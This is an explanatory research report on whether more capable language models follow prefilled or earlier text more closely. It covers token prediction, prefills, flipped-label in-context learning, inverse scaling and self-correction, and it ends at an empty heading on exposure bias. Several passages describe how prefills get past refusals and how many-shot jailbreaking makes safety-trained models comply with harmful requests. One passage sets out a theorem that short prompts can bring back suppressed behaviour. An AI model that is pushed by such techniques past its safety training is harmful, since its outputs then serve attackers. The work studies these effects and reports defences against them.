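# Does greater capability make language models more bound by the text already written?

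## How a language model continues text already in front of it

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all work by repeating this operation thousands of times. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the text already written influences what follows, even when someone else wrote it and presented it as the model's own writing. It is an open question whether that influence grows or shrinks as models become more capable. Better prediction might make a model follow the text more closely, or greater skill might make it better at correcting a bad start. The answer depends largely on how one defines "capable" and measures influence.

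### One token at a time

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the standard definition: a language model is a conditional distribution over next tokens, given a context. For a model that answers questions it helps to split the context into the prompt, x, and the part of the answer that already exists, y₁ to yₜ₋₁. At step t the model then supplies

P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, adding up to 1. To write an answer the software runs a loop, which *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) sets out: it computes the distribution, draws a token from it, appends that token to the sequence and goes round again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is the product of the steps, as *PrefillShare* (2026), a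 paper on running models efficiently, writes it:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and after the words "The capital is", the model assigns a probability of 97% to "Canberra" and 2% to "Sydney" (the figures are invented). It will sample "Sydney" in about two runs out of a hundred. If somebody types "The capital is Sydney" into the answer and has the software continue from there, the model receives the same tokens as in one of those runs. It then computes the same distribution for the next token, because the formula doesn't take into account who chose each word.

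One can see what forcing does change by cutting the product after the first k tokens:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ … yₖ | x) · P(yₖ₊₁ … yₙ | x, y₁ … yₖ)

Sampling seldom produces an opening whose probability, P(y₁ … yₖ | x), is small. Forcing the opening sets that probability to 1 and doesn't change the probability of the continuation given that opening. Evaluators force openings to study behaviour that would otherwise take a long time to appear.

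Reading given text and writing new text are parts of one process. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the work into a pass over the input and a token-by-token phase, and notes that both use the same model. Engineers call the pass over the input "prefilling", a term that concerns memory and speed. This report uses the word in an unrelated sense, to mean supplying the start of the model's answer.

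Tokens carry no label showing whether the model or someone else wrote them, but an improbable token can be a clue. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own preceding prediction. If the model had given "Sydney" a 2% probability, the word would raise that signal just as much if the model had drawn it by chance as if someone else had written it. A model can therefore at most infer from the signal that it didn't write the text.

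### Turns, reasoning traces and prefills

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of books, web pages, code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues any document in the manner the document suggests. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that a model never encounters the consequences of its own outputs during pretraining, since every word it conditions on comes from elsewhere. The second stage, post-training, consists of instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good replies), safety training, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as using dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and optimising the Assistant's replies. Because only those replies are optimised,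 a post-trained model might well react differently to the same sentence depending on whether it appears in the user's turn or the Assistant's.

A language model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. According to *Chat templates*, in Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, the software turns a list of messages into one string and inserts control tokens to mark where each speaker begins and ends. To obtain a reply, it adds the marker that opens an Assistant turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead. Text inside the Assistant's markers is *assistant-side text*. Because the software writes the markers, whoever controls the software can put any words inside them.

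A *prefill* is text that someone else puts at the start of the model's turn, or inside it, for the model to continue. In the Hugging Face example, the answer already begins with the first characters of a record in JSON, a data format, and the software removes the end-of-message token so that the model has to complete the record. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefills for skipping preambles, enforcing formats and keeping a role-play character consistent. Attackers use them to get past refusals. Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept a prefilled final message, according to the software vendor Agno's release notes, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). A conversation with those models can still contain earlier Assistant turns, as long as a user message comes last.

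Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, step-by-step thinking in a separate block before the answer, which complicates comparing prefills. Putting words into the answer closes the reasoning block, as Hugging Face warns, so the model cannot reason before answering, whereas putting words into the reasoning block leaves it open. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of tampering: inserting reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence, inserting about the first 25 words of an answer, and inserting an entire earlier turn in which the Assistant has supposedly committed itself, followed by a user's request for a final answer.

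The *prefix* is all the text a model has before it when it chooses the next token, including instructions, user messages, search results, the model's own earlier words and any prefill. Within the prefix, text the model itself produced in that situation is *on-policy*, and text that someone inserted or edited is *off-policy*. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action.) Off-policy text can be correct, such as a flawless paragraph written by another model. A model's own arithmetic mistake is still on-policy, and if it makes further mistakes more likely, the effect is called *self-conditioning*.

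Wang and colleagues also distinguish two reactions. A model shows *detection* when, if asked, it answers that a passage is not its own. It shows *resistance* when it stops following the passage and moves back towards its usual behaviour, whether or not it comments on the passage's source. A related term, *recovery*, means reaching the right answer, or the usual behaviour, despite a misleading prefix.

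### The question, and three things "capability" can mean

In these terms, the question is whether the same prefix changes a model's behaviour more or less as capability rises. To measure that change, we need to compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour on the same task without the disputed passage. Comparing models is harder because a passage that one model could easily have written may be very unlike what another would write. Giving every model identical text therefore doesn't control for how unfamiliar the text is to each one.

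Capability can mean *parameter count*, the number of adjustable values inside the model, or *benchmark skill*, the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many such tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Capability can also mean the *ability to reason at length* before answering, which may change while the parameter count stays the same, since the same model can write a long reasoning trace, a short one or none.

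A model's capability does not depend only on its size, and a small recent model can outscore a large old one. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it has. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds that skill per parameter has improved on reasoning benchmarks, but storage of facts per parameter has not. Developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders can only estimate size, which that paper does from a model's factual knowledge.

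The word "larger" can refer to more than parameter count. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) uses it for models with more training compute, whether the compute went into more parameters or more data. *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter et al., 2024) compares small and large models from the same family, which is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of size. A 2023 model and a 2026 model differ in size, skill, reasoning and post-training, and any of these could explain a difference in how they respond to a prefix.

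### What it is in a text that holds a model

Suppose a model's turn already contains the beginning of a list: "Australia: Sydney! Canada: Toronto! Turkey:". If the model continues with "Ankara!", it keeps the list's *task* (name each country's capital) and its excitable *style*, but departs from its *implied author*, the sort of person who would have written those lines and who evidently mistakes the biggest city for the capital. "Istanbul!" would follow the implied author, even though the list doesn't yet give a capital for Turkey. If a user later asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney", it is following the list's *assertion*.

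The implied author is the least obvious of these. Andreas imagines a model that has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to draw "sentient". To write a plausible next sentence, the model must now predict what else someone who thinks vegetables are sentient would believe. The model had no prior commitment to that belief, but after one random draw the context constrains the beliefs of a hypothetical author. For the task, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar job from the look of the examples, as when film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" point to sentiment classification. In task learning, it picks up a new rule from how inputs and labels are paired. A model that only recognises the task can follow a set of examples faithfully while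 ignoring whether their labels are correct.

A model may drop a false claim in the earlier text but keep the text's tone. Researchers will then find that the text strongly influenced the output if they score tone, but will miss this influence if they score only correct answers.

### How to measure the hold, and why the choice matters

The usual method compares accuracy with and without the misleading text. Suppose this text lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 70% and model B's from 50% to 35%.

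| Measure | Model A | Model B | Larger effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss, in percentage points | 20 | 15 | A |
| Share of accuracy kept | 78% | 70% | B |
| Growth in errors | 10% to 30%, threefold | 50% to 65%, 1.3-fold | A |
| Fall in the odds of a correct answer | 9 to 2.3, a factor of 3.9 | 1 to 0.54, a factor of 1.9 | A |

If A is the more capable model, a researcher who counts the percentage points of accuracy lost will report that capability makes a prefix more powerful, while one who measures the share of accuracy kept will report the opposite from the same data. Such reversals occur with real models. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) examines how models that read images cope with changes in resolution. One robustness measure in the paper ranks a model with 2 billion parameters above one with 8 billion, and another reverses the order.

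Samsami and colleagues argue for measuring relative loss, the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%. Both lose five points, but their relative losses are 6.25% and 8.33%. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) uses "normalized accuracy", accuracy with the distractor divided by accuracy without it, which equals one minus the relative loss.

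Medical statisticians have a better reason than convenience for using relative loss. In *Mindel C. Sheps*, Huitfeldt (2022) recounts an argument that Sheps, a biostatistician, made in 1958. A harmful exposure can only kill people who would otherwise have survived, so the natural measure is the share of would-be survivors whom it harms. By this measure, the bad prefix spoiled 22% of the answers A would have got right and 30% of B's. The argument assumes that the exposure never helps anyone, which is doubtful for a weak model that guesses a lot. If the prefix spoiled 20 of B's 50 correct answers and turned five wrong guesses into right ones, B would still score 35% but would have kept only 60% of its correct answers.

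A bad prefix may instead work like a loss of ability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to general capability and the score on each benchmark, steep in the middle and flat towards the ends. If a bad prefix pushes a model down such a curve, a point lost near 90% represents a bigger push than a point lost near 50%. The odds are then the right thing to compare, and on the log-odds scale A has moved more than twice as far as B. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, prefer whichever measure would stay constant from group to group under a believable mechanism. The mechanism for prefixes is itself in dispute, so it is safest to look at both accuracies and distrust a trend that appears on only one scale.

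*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on misleading advice from users. It reports the relative drop in performance on all tasks and on only those the agent solved without the advice. The researchers hold that the second figure isolates the effect of the advice, but it does so only if the agent consistently solves the same tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would, on average, fail half of its solved tasks on a second attempt even with no misleading advice, so the second figure needs to be compared with a rerun of those tasks without the advice.

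Accuracy is a coarse instrument in any case. A prefix might cut the probability of the right answer from 95% to 55% and leave it the top answer, and a test that looks only at the top answer would record no effect. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) therefore scores a context c by how far it shifts the whole distribution of answers a to a question q:

persuasion score = Σ P(a | c, q) · log [ P(a | c, q) / P(a | q) ], summed over all answers a

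The score is zero when the context changes nothing. With only two possible answers, the shift from 95% to 55% scores about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Because the score counts movement in any direction, including towards the truth, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, measure how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target.

A model can also give a wrong answer because it departs from the text in front of it. In one test from McKenzie and colleagues, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling, and it fails if it corrects the spelling.

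That test comes from a contest for examples of *inverse scaling*, in which larger models in a family do worse than smaller ones on the same test. McKenzie and colleagues define it as performance on a task getting worse as the model gets better at its original training objective, predicting text. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to any factor that can be scaled up, including the length of the reasoning. Inverse scaling is a stronger claim than saying that existing text affects more capable models more. Model A lost more points than model B but still scored higher with the bad prefix, 70% to 35%. Inverse scaling would require A to score below B. Trends can also reverse with scale, so results from a few small models don't reliably predict how large ones will perform. McKenzie and colleagues call a trend U-shaped when performance falls and then recovers, and inverted-U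 when it rises and then falls.

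## The view that better prediction binds a model more tightly

The argument that stronger models should be more bound by the text so far starts from pretraining, which trains a model to predict text. The text so far is evidence about who is writing and what that writer will put next. A better predictor extracts more from this evidence, so it should follow the earlier text more closely. If that is right, a capable model whose own turn contains a foolish sentence will continue in a similarly foolish way, and more convincingly than a weak model could.

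### What prediction rewards

A language model trained on records of chess games learns to predict the next move, whereas a chess program built to win plays the strongest move it can find, however badly the opening was played. If the first ten moves look like a beginner's, the eleventh will most likely be a beginner's move too, and the model lowers its prediction error by predicting one. A weaker predictor may not recognize the beginner's play and may predict an average move instead, which would be a stronger move.

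An influential account from alignment research calls such a model a simulator and the characters whose words it produces simulacra. In this account, the model is something like a law of physics, a rule that turns the present state of a text into the next one, whether the text is an expert's or a crank's. Beliefs, aims and skill belong to the simulacra. The model's ability limits how clever a simulacrum can be, but a capable model can still produce a stupid one. Whoever writes the prefix strongly influences which simulacrum appears.

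Critics of this account point out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a person can easily multiply two primes and publish the product followed by its factors, but predicting the factors from the product is hard. So a predictor may be far more capable than the people it predicts, though pretraining still doesn't reward it for improving on them.

### Inferring the writer

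Suppose a model doesn't know which of several writers produced the prefix. Its prediction is then an average over the writers, each weighted by how probable the prefix has made them:

P(next | prefix) = Σ P(w | prefix) · P(next | w, prefix), summed over all writers w

Suppose a worked calculation was written by either a careful writer, who gets 2% of steps wrong, or a careless one, who gets 50% wrong, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Before seeing any steps, the model assigns an error a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8%. The careless writer accounts for 0.05 of that 0.068, so after one wrong step, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to about 74%. The chance of another error then rises to 0.26 × 0.02 + 0.74 × 0.5, or about 37%.

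A blunter predictor also distinguishes the careful writer from the careless one, but it assigns them error rates of 10% and 20%, so the same mistake barely changes its estimate of which one wrote the text. The last column of the table shows a sharp predictor with a prior of only 1 in 1,000 on the careless writer.

| Errors read so far | Sharp predictor | Blunt predictor | Sharp predictor, careless writer rare |
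|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 11% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 37% | 12% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 49% | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 15% | 47% |

The sharp predictor also recovers more easily from an error in the prefix. If five correct steps follow the single error, the probability it assigns to another mistake drops to 6.2%, slightly below where it began. The balance of evidence in the prefix binds it, so later correct steps can outweigh an earlier error.

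The example also shows a gap in the argument, because a predictor that interprets evidence more accurately doesn't necessarily react to it more strongly. A bad predictor might assign the two writers error rates of 0.1% and 90%. One mistake would then raise its estimated chance of another from 9% to 89%, and training it on real calculations would make it react less. Better prediction binds a model more tightly to a passage if weaker models underrate what the passage reveals, and less tightly if they overrate it, for instance by treating a typing slip as a sign of ignorance.

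### Learning from examples as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same kind of average to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In their setting a hidden concept generates each training document. One such concept is the layout of a short biography, which moves from name to nationality to occupation. To predict well, the model has to infer the concept from the text, and it does the same when it meets a prompt:

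p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability. Each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that is below 1 on average, so after many examples only the right concept counts. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions then become as good as they can be. Their proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the awkward joins between examples destroy. (Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".)

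Xie and colleagues' proof assumes a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, so it can't compare large models with small ones. Their experiments do compare them, using a tiny artificial language with five concepts. Transformers of 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text equally well, but with 64 examples in the prompt they reached 81% and 85% accuracy. The margins of error overlap, and with a larger vocabulary both scored 98%. A recurrent network, an older design, had a quarter of the larger transformer's parameters and predicted ordinary text slightly worse, yet it reached 96%. General skill at prediction therefore doesn't determine how much a model learns from its prompt. All this learning was also limited to concepts from training. When the prompts used new concepts, the transformer tested failed to learn them.

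It is doubtful that real language models carry out Bayesian inference. A Bayesian's expectation must stay the same on average as new data arrive, a condition known as the martingale property. In the example above, a correct step lowers the sharp predictor's expectation of an error from 6.8% to 4.6% and an error raises it to 37%, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 6.8%. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on extracting expert knowledge from language models, reports evidence that language models violate this condition.

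Bayesian formulas nevertheless describe the behaviour well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve for how performance changes with the number of examples, with terms for the prior probability of each task, the probability of each example and the efficiency of learning. The curve fitted results from GPT-2 models of several sizes as accurately as existing curves did. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a similar model of belief updating to a language model that is given examples with swapped labels while researchers alter its internal activity. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the language model's behaviour on held-out cases.

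### A theorem about prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the mixture to behaviour that developers have tried to train away. They write the probability a model assigns to a stretch of text as

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved source of text, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. Every sentence has a score between −1 (bad) and +1 (good). The theorem needs three assumptions:

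- α is greater than zero, so training has made the behaviour rare without removing it.
- The average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. For text drawn from P₋, each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, however long the text already is.

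Wolf and colleagues then prove that some prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin.

The length depends on α only through a logarithm. If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer, so that α is one in a billion, raises that only to 4.9. Doubling β halves the length. In the two-writer example, β is the evidence gained per step. On text by the careless writer, the sharp predictor gains about 1.27 nats per step, nearly thirty times as much as the blunt one's 0.044.

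Model size doesn't appear in the formula. The theorem supports the claim that greater capability binds a model more tightly only if larger models separate good and bad sources more sharply and α doesn't shrink fast enough to offset this. Wolf and colleagues didn't test either condition. They ran their main experiments on a single chat model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and used versions fine-tuned for particular behaviours as stand-ins for P₋, since nobody can extract the real components. The fitted value of log(1/α)/β was 3 sentences, close to the prompt length at which the chat model began to behave badly. In the pretrained version, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier to reach with a prompt. That comparison is between stages of training, so it doesn't show the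 effect of size.

The theorem covers only the next sentence, so it allows for a model that writes one bad sentence and then improves. Texts that start badly and then improve also make the assumption about β harder to defend. They can't belong to P₋, which has to stay bad after any prompt, so they count towards P₊. The more of them a model has learned, the more probable a bad opening becomes under P₊, and the weaker the evidence it gives that the text comes from P₋.

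Well-behaved text also constrains a model. Under Wolf and colleagues' bound, a conversation requires more misleading text than a single prompt, because each well-behaved reply from the model adds evidence for P₊. In their experiment, a well-behaved opening passage delayed the change by about one sentence.

### Flipped labels and model size

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that size matters. The researchers gave models examples of a classification task with some or all of the labels swapped, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The models then classified new items, and the researchers scored their answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the swap keeps its usual accuracy, one that guesses at random falls to 50%, and one that adopts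 the swapped rule falls below 50%.

The experiment used six two-way classification tasks, 16 examples per class and five families of models. Swapping the labels in the examples hardly changed the accuracy of small models, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them swapped. The cleanest comparison is within Google's PaLM family, whose versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters share the same training data and procedure. Only the large PaLM models followed the swapped labels, and accuracy fell as low as 31%. Size was not always enough, since no GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, scored clearly below random guessing.

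In a companion test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn the rule only from the examples. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. Following swapped labels is therefore partly a skill, and a user who wanted the labels reversed would consider the 22.5% score a success.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, report the same pattern in both base and chat versions of Llama models, but explain it differently. They analyse a one-layer transformer that solves regression problems from examples, and treat the rank of one of its weight matrices as its size. The best small model uses only the few directions along which the data vary most, while the best large one uses them all, including those that carry mostly noise. On this account, a large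 model follows bad examples because it uses more of the information in them, including the noise, and its inference may be worse than the small model's.

Later work on small open models muddies the trend. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran eight tasks on eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and up to eight examples. The paper concludes that such models never override the meaning of labels, but it measures overriding by counting answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do. The accuracy figures are more useful. They include three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, shown here with eight correctly labelled examples and then with eight swapped ones:

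| Task | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 84.2% → 66.9% | 90.7% → 81.6% | 93.1% → 63.0% |
| News topics | 77.7% → 68.4% | 85.0% → 66.2% | 86.7% → 46.9% |
| Hate speech | 73.0% → 35.9% | 69.1% → 57.3% | 75.1% → 43.1% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 65.7% → 49.5% | 72.5% → 59.3% | 78.0% → 72.2% |

On six of the eight tasks, the largest model lost more accuracy than the smallest, both in percentage points and as a share of accuracy. But the middle model lost fewer points than the smallest on five of them, and on the MRPC paraphrase task the loss shrank steadily with size. Three models are too few to establish a curve, and the loss didn't change consistently in one direction as size increased.

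Models also don't start to follow swapped labels at a fixed size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) finds that models with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters learn them on some tasks. Pretraining still affects how well models do this. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) scored LLaMA and Falcon models against whichever rule the examples taught, and the models usually did significantly worse on the swapped rule than on the ordinary one.

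Small models may also be bound by the set of answers used in the examples. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters put 42% to 67% of their probability on five nonsense words after reading examples labelled with them. A test that scores only whether a model has learned the rule would miss that these models had adopted the set of permitted answers, and would make small models look less bound by the examples than they are.

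Flipped labels favour the prediction argument because the model can learn the convention only from the examples. In a maths problem, by contrast, the model can check the answer for itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) places a conflicting answer in a written-out solution to a school maths problem. Three models with 7 billion parameters almost always followed that answer, and their accuracy was 2% or less. Across models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, the effect weakened steadily with size. A strong predictor can work out that the stated answer doesn't fit the problem, so it can use the problem as evidence against the answer.

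### Hundreds of examples

Long prompts make a harsher test possible. For Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), researchers filled a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and then added a new request. With a handful of dialogues, safety-trained models still refused. With up to 256, they increasingly complied. Performance on harmless tasks improved with the number of examples in the same pattern, a power law, which suggests that ordinary in-context learning is at work. If n is the number of examples, the law for the negative log-probability of the compliant reply has the form

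−log P(reply) ≈ C · n^(−a)

With a = 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples halve the left-hand side.

Larger models often needed fewer examples. Anthropic attributes this to their being better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks, which is the prediction argument applied to assistants. The example dialogues are text about an assistant within a prompt, so they needn't carry the markers of the model's own turn. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates the power law on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. This confirms the effect of adding examples, but it doesn't test the effect of adding parameters because it covers only one model size.

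### When larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, produced 11 datasets on which performance fell with scale. They trace the failures to four causes. One is correct but misleading examples, which fits the prediction argument well. Another is a preference for repeating memorised text over following instructions in the prompt. This counts against the argument, because the larger model fails when the prompt constrains it too little. The other two are imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data and an easy distractor task that draws the model away from the real one.

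The clearest case of misleading examples is a task called hindsight neglect, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. In every example, people who took good bets won and people who took bad ones lost. The model is then asked about a bad bet that won, such as one where someone accepted an 80% chance of losing $100 for a 20% chance of winning $10. The expected value is −$78, so the answer is no. But the examples, though accurate, fit the rule "yes if they won" as well as the intended rule, so the model followed whichever it already found more probable. Larger models more often followed the wrong one.

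Part of this trend reversed within months. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 tasks and found that performance on six of them fell and then recovered as models grew. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made performance on every task either U-shaped or flat, and adding intermediate reasoning steps turned many of the U-shaped curves into improvement with scale. One good example thus counteracted much of the harm, as one would expect if the models were using the prompt as evidence about the task.

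Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse, in model families that include Llama (1 to 405 billion parameters). On these problems, small Llama models scored 48% to 68% and large ones 41% to 54%. The researchers chose the problems because they showed this pattern, and in a big enough benchmark some would show it by chance. As the title indicates, limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking. The problems contain no misleading prefix, and the reversal suggests that the cause lies in how large models write their own answers.

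### What survives post-training

Post-training optimises the models people use for more than prediction, so an argument from the pretraining objective might not apply to them. The evidence on flipped labels partly supports this. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, stayed at or above chance at every size, even with every label swapped. In Krishna Kumar's data, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters started at almost the same accuracy on film reviews, but the base version fell to 37.4% and the instruction-tuned version to 47.4%.

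But instruction tuning doesn't weaken every kind of influence that a prompt's text has on a model. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points, so tuning had made it better at learning a rule from examples when the labels had no familiar meaning to interfere. And text-davinci-002, whose accuracy fell most steeply when labels were swapped, belongs to a family that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues' results on chat models are further evidence that the effect of size can persist after post-training.

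The last column of the table of writers shows what would happen if post-training only made a bad source improbable. One error would barely change the prediction, but after three it would be nearly as bad as without post-training. Real assistants have behaved much like this. When Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts that looked like the many-dialogue attack, the attack needed more dialogues but still produced harmful replies. Classifying and modifying the prompt before the model received it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Arora and colleagues, who studied instruction-tuned models, report that their Bayesian curves accurately predict when examples will bring back a suppressed behaviour.

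The 2024 finding that larger models need fewer examples is the scaling evidence that post-training calls into question least, because the researchers tested models that already had safety training. But it concerns prompts that repeat one pattern many times. A prefill of a dozen words supplies far less evidence, and developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for abandoning a bad start. The finding also doesn't show that a model's own slips bind it in the same way as a long run of invented dialogues, since a single slip may be surrounded by plenty of good work.

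## The views that skill frees a model or that training decides

The prediction argument is weakest for a single mistake in otherwise good work. Competent people usually fix the mistakes they notice, so a model that predicts competent writing well should predict the fix. One view is therefore that the ability to recover from a bad prefix grows with skill, which makes stronger models less bound by earlier text. A rival view is that a model recovers only if its training contained bad prefixes and rewarded it for recovering from them, and that size and skill predict little by themselves.

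### A third writer

In the earlier mixture of a careful and a careless writer, a single error raised the chance of another to 37%. The result changes with a third writer, who gets 20% of steps wrong but retracts an error in the next step four times out of five, and otherwise carries on as before. The careless writer keeps a prior of 10%, the new one gets 40% and the careful one has the remaining 50%. After one error, the third writer is the most probable author, at 57%. The error is still evidence about the writer, but the model now gives a retraction a probability of 46% and a further error only 20%.

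Only the third writer ever retracts anything, so one retraction identifies that writer, and the next error has an 80% chance of being retracted. Software agents show a slightly similar pattern. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors within the same task. Agents recovered by themselves from 76.0% of later errors when the earlier error was of the same type, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. But the errors that recur may be easier to fix.

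The third writer's effect depends on how often such writers appear in the training text. With a prior of 1% instead of 40%, the chance of a retraction after an error drops to about 2%. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that people who spot an error in an article they are writing just delete the line. The finished page looks like the work of the careful writer.

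### Rewards and checks

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing the text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the goal. In the version that Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer gets a score r of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

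A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose 16 answers all open with the same misreading of the problem, and two of them turn round and reach the right result. Those two get +2.6 and the other 14 get −0.4, however smoothly the 14 follow on from their opening.

A stronger model can also check a claim. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested partly pretrained OLMo-2 models on worked solutions with small planted errors that led to wrong answers. The models continued each solution after the word "Wait,” was added. These open models had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Across six tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute averaged 0.76. On school maths problems, the trend also held without the added word. Accuracy also rose with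 size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

This is the best evidence for the skill view, but stronger models solve more problems with or without a planted error. The results show that stronger models get past errors more often, but not how much less the errors influence them. The models also did worse with their own errors than with planted ones. The correlation between accuracy and compute for their own errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 depending on the task, although the models increasingly acknowledged that something was wrong. That test used only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, so it selected for hard problems.

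Other work supports this view. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures how much a model gains by checking its own answers and favouring those it rates best. The smallest models gained nothing, and with some checking methods the relative gain grew with pretraining compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reviews failed runs and reports that newer agents adapt to mistakes markedly better and are less likely to repeat an action that has failed.

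*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compares three models on school maths and finds that the weakest corrected a larger share of its own errors, a result highlighted by *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents. GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, fixed 16.7%. This seems to count against the view that skill frees a model, but the strongest model failed only 6% of the problems, presumably the hardest, so the two models were not correcting the same errors. Planting identical errors avoids this problem but tests models on text they didn't write.

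### Exposure bias

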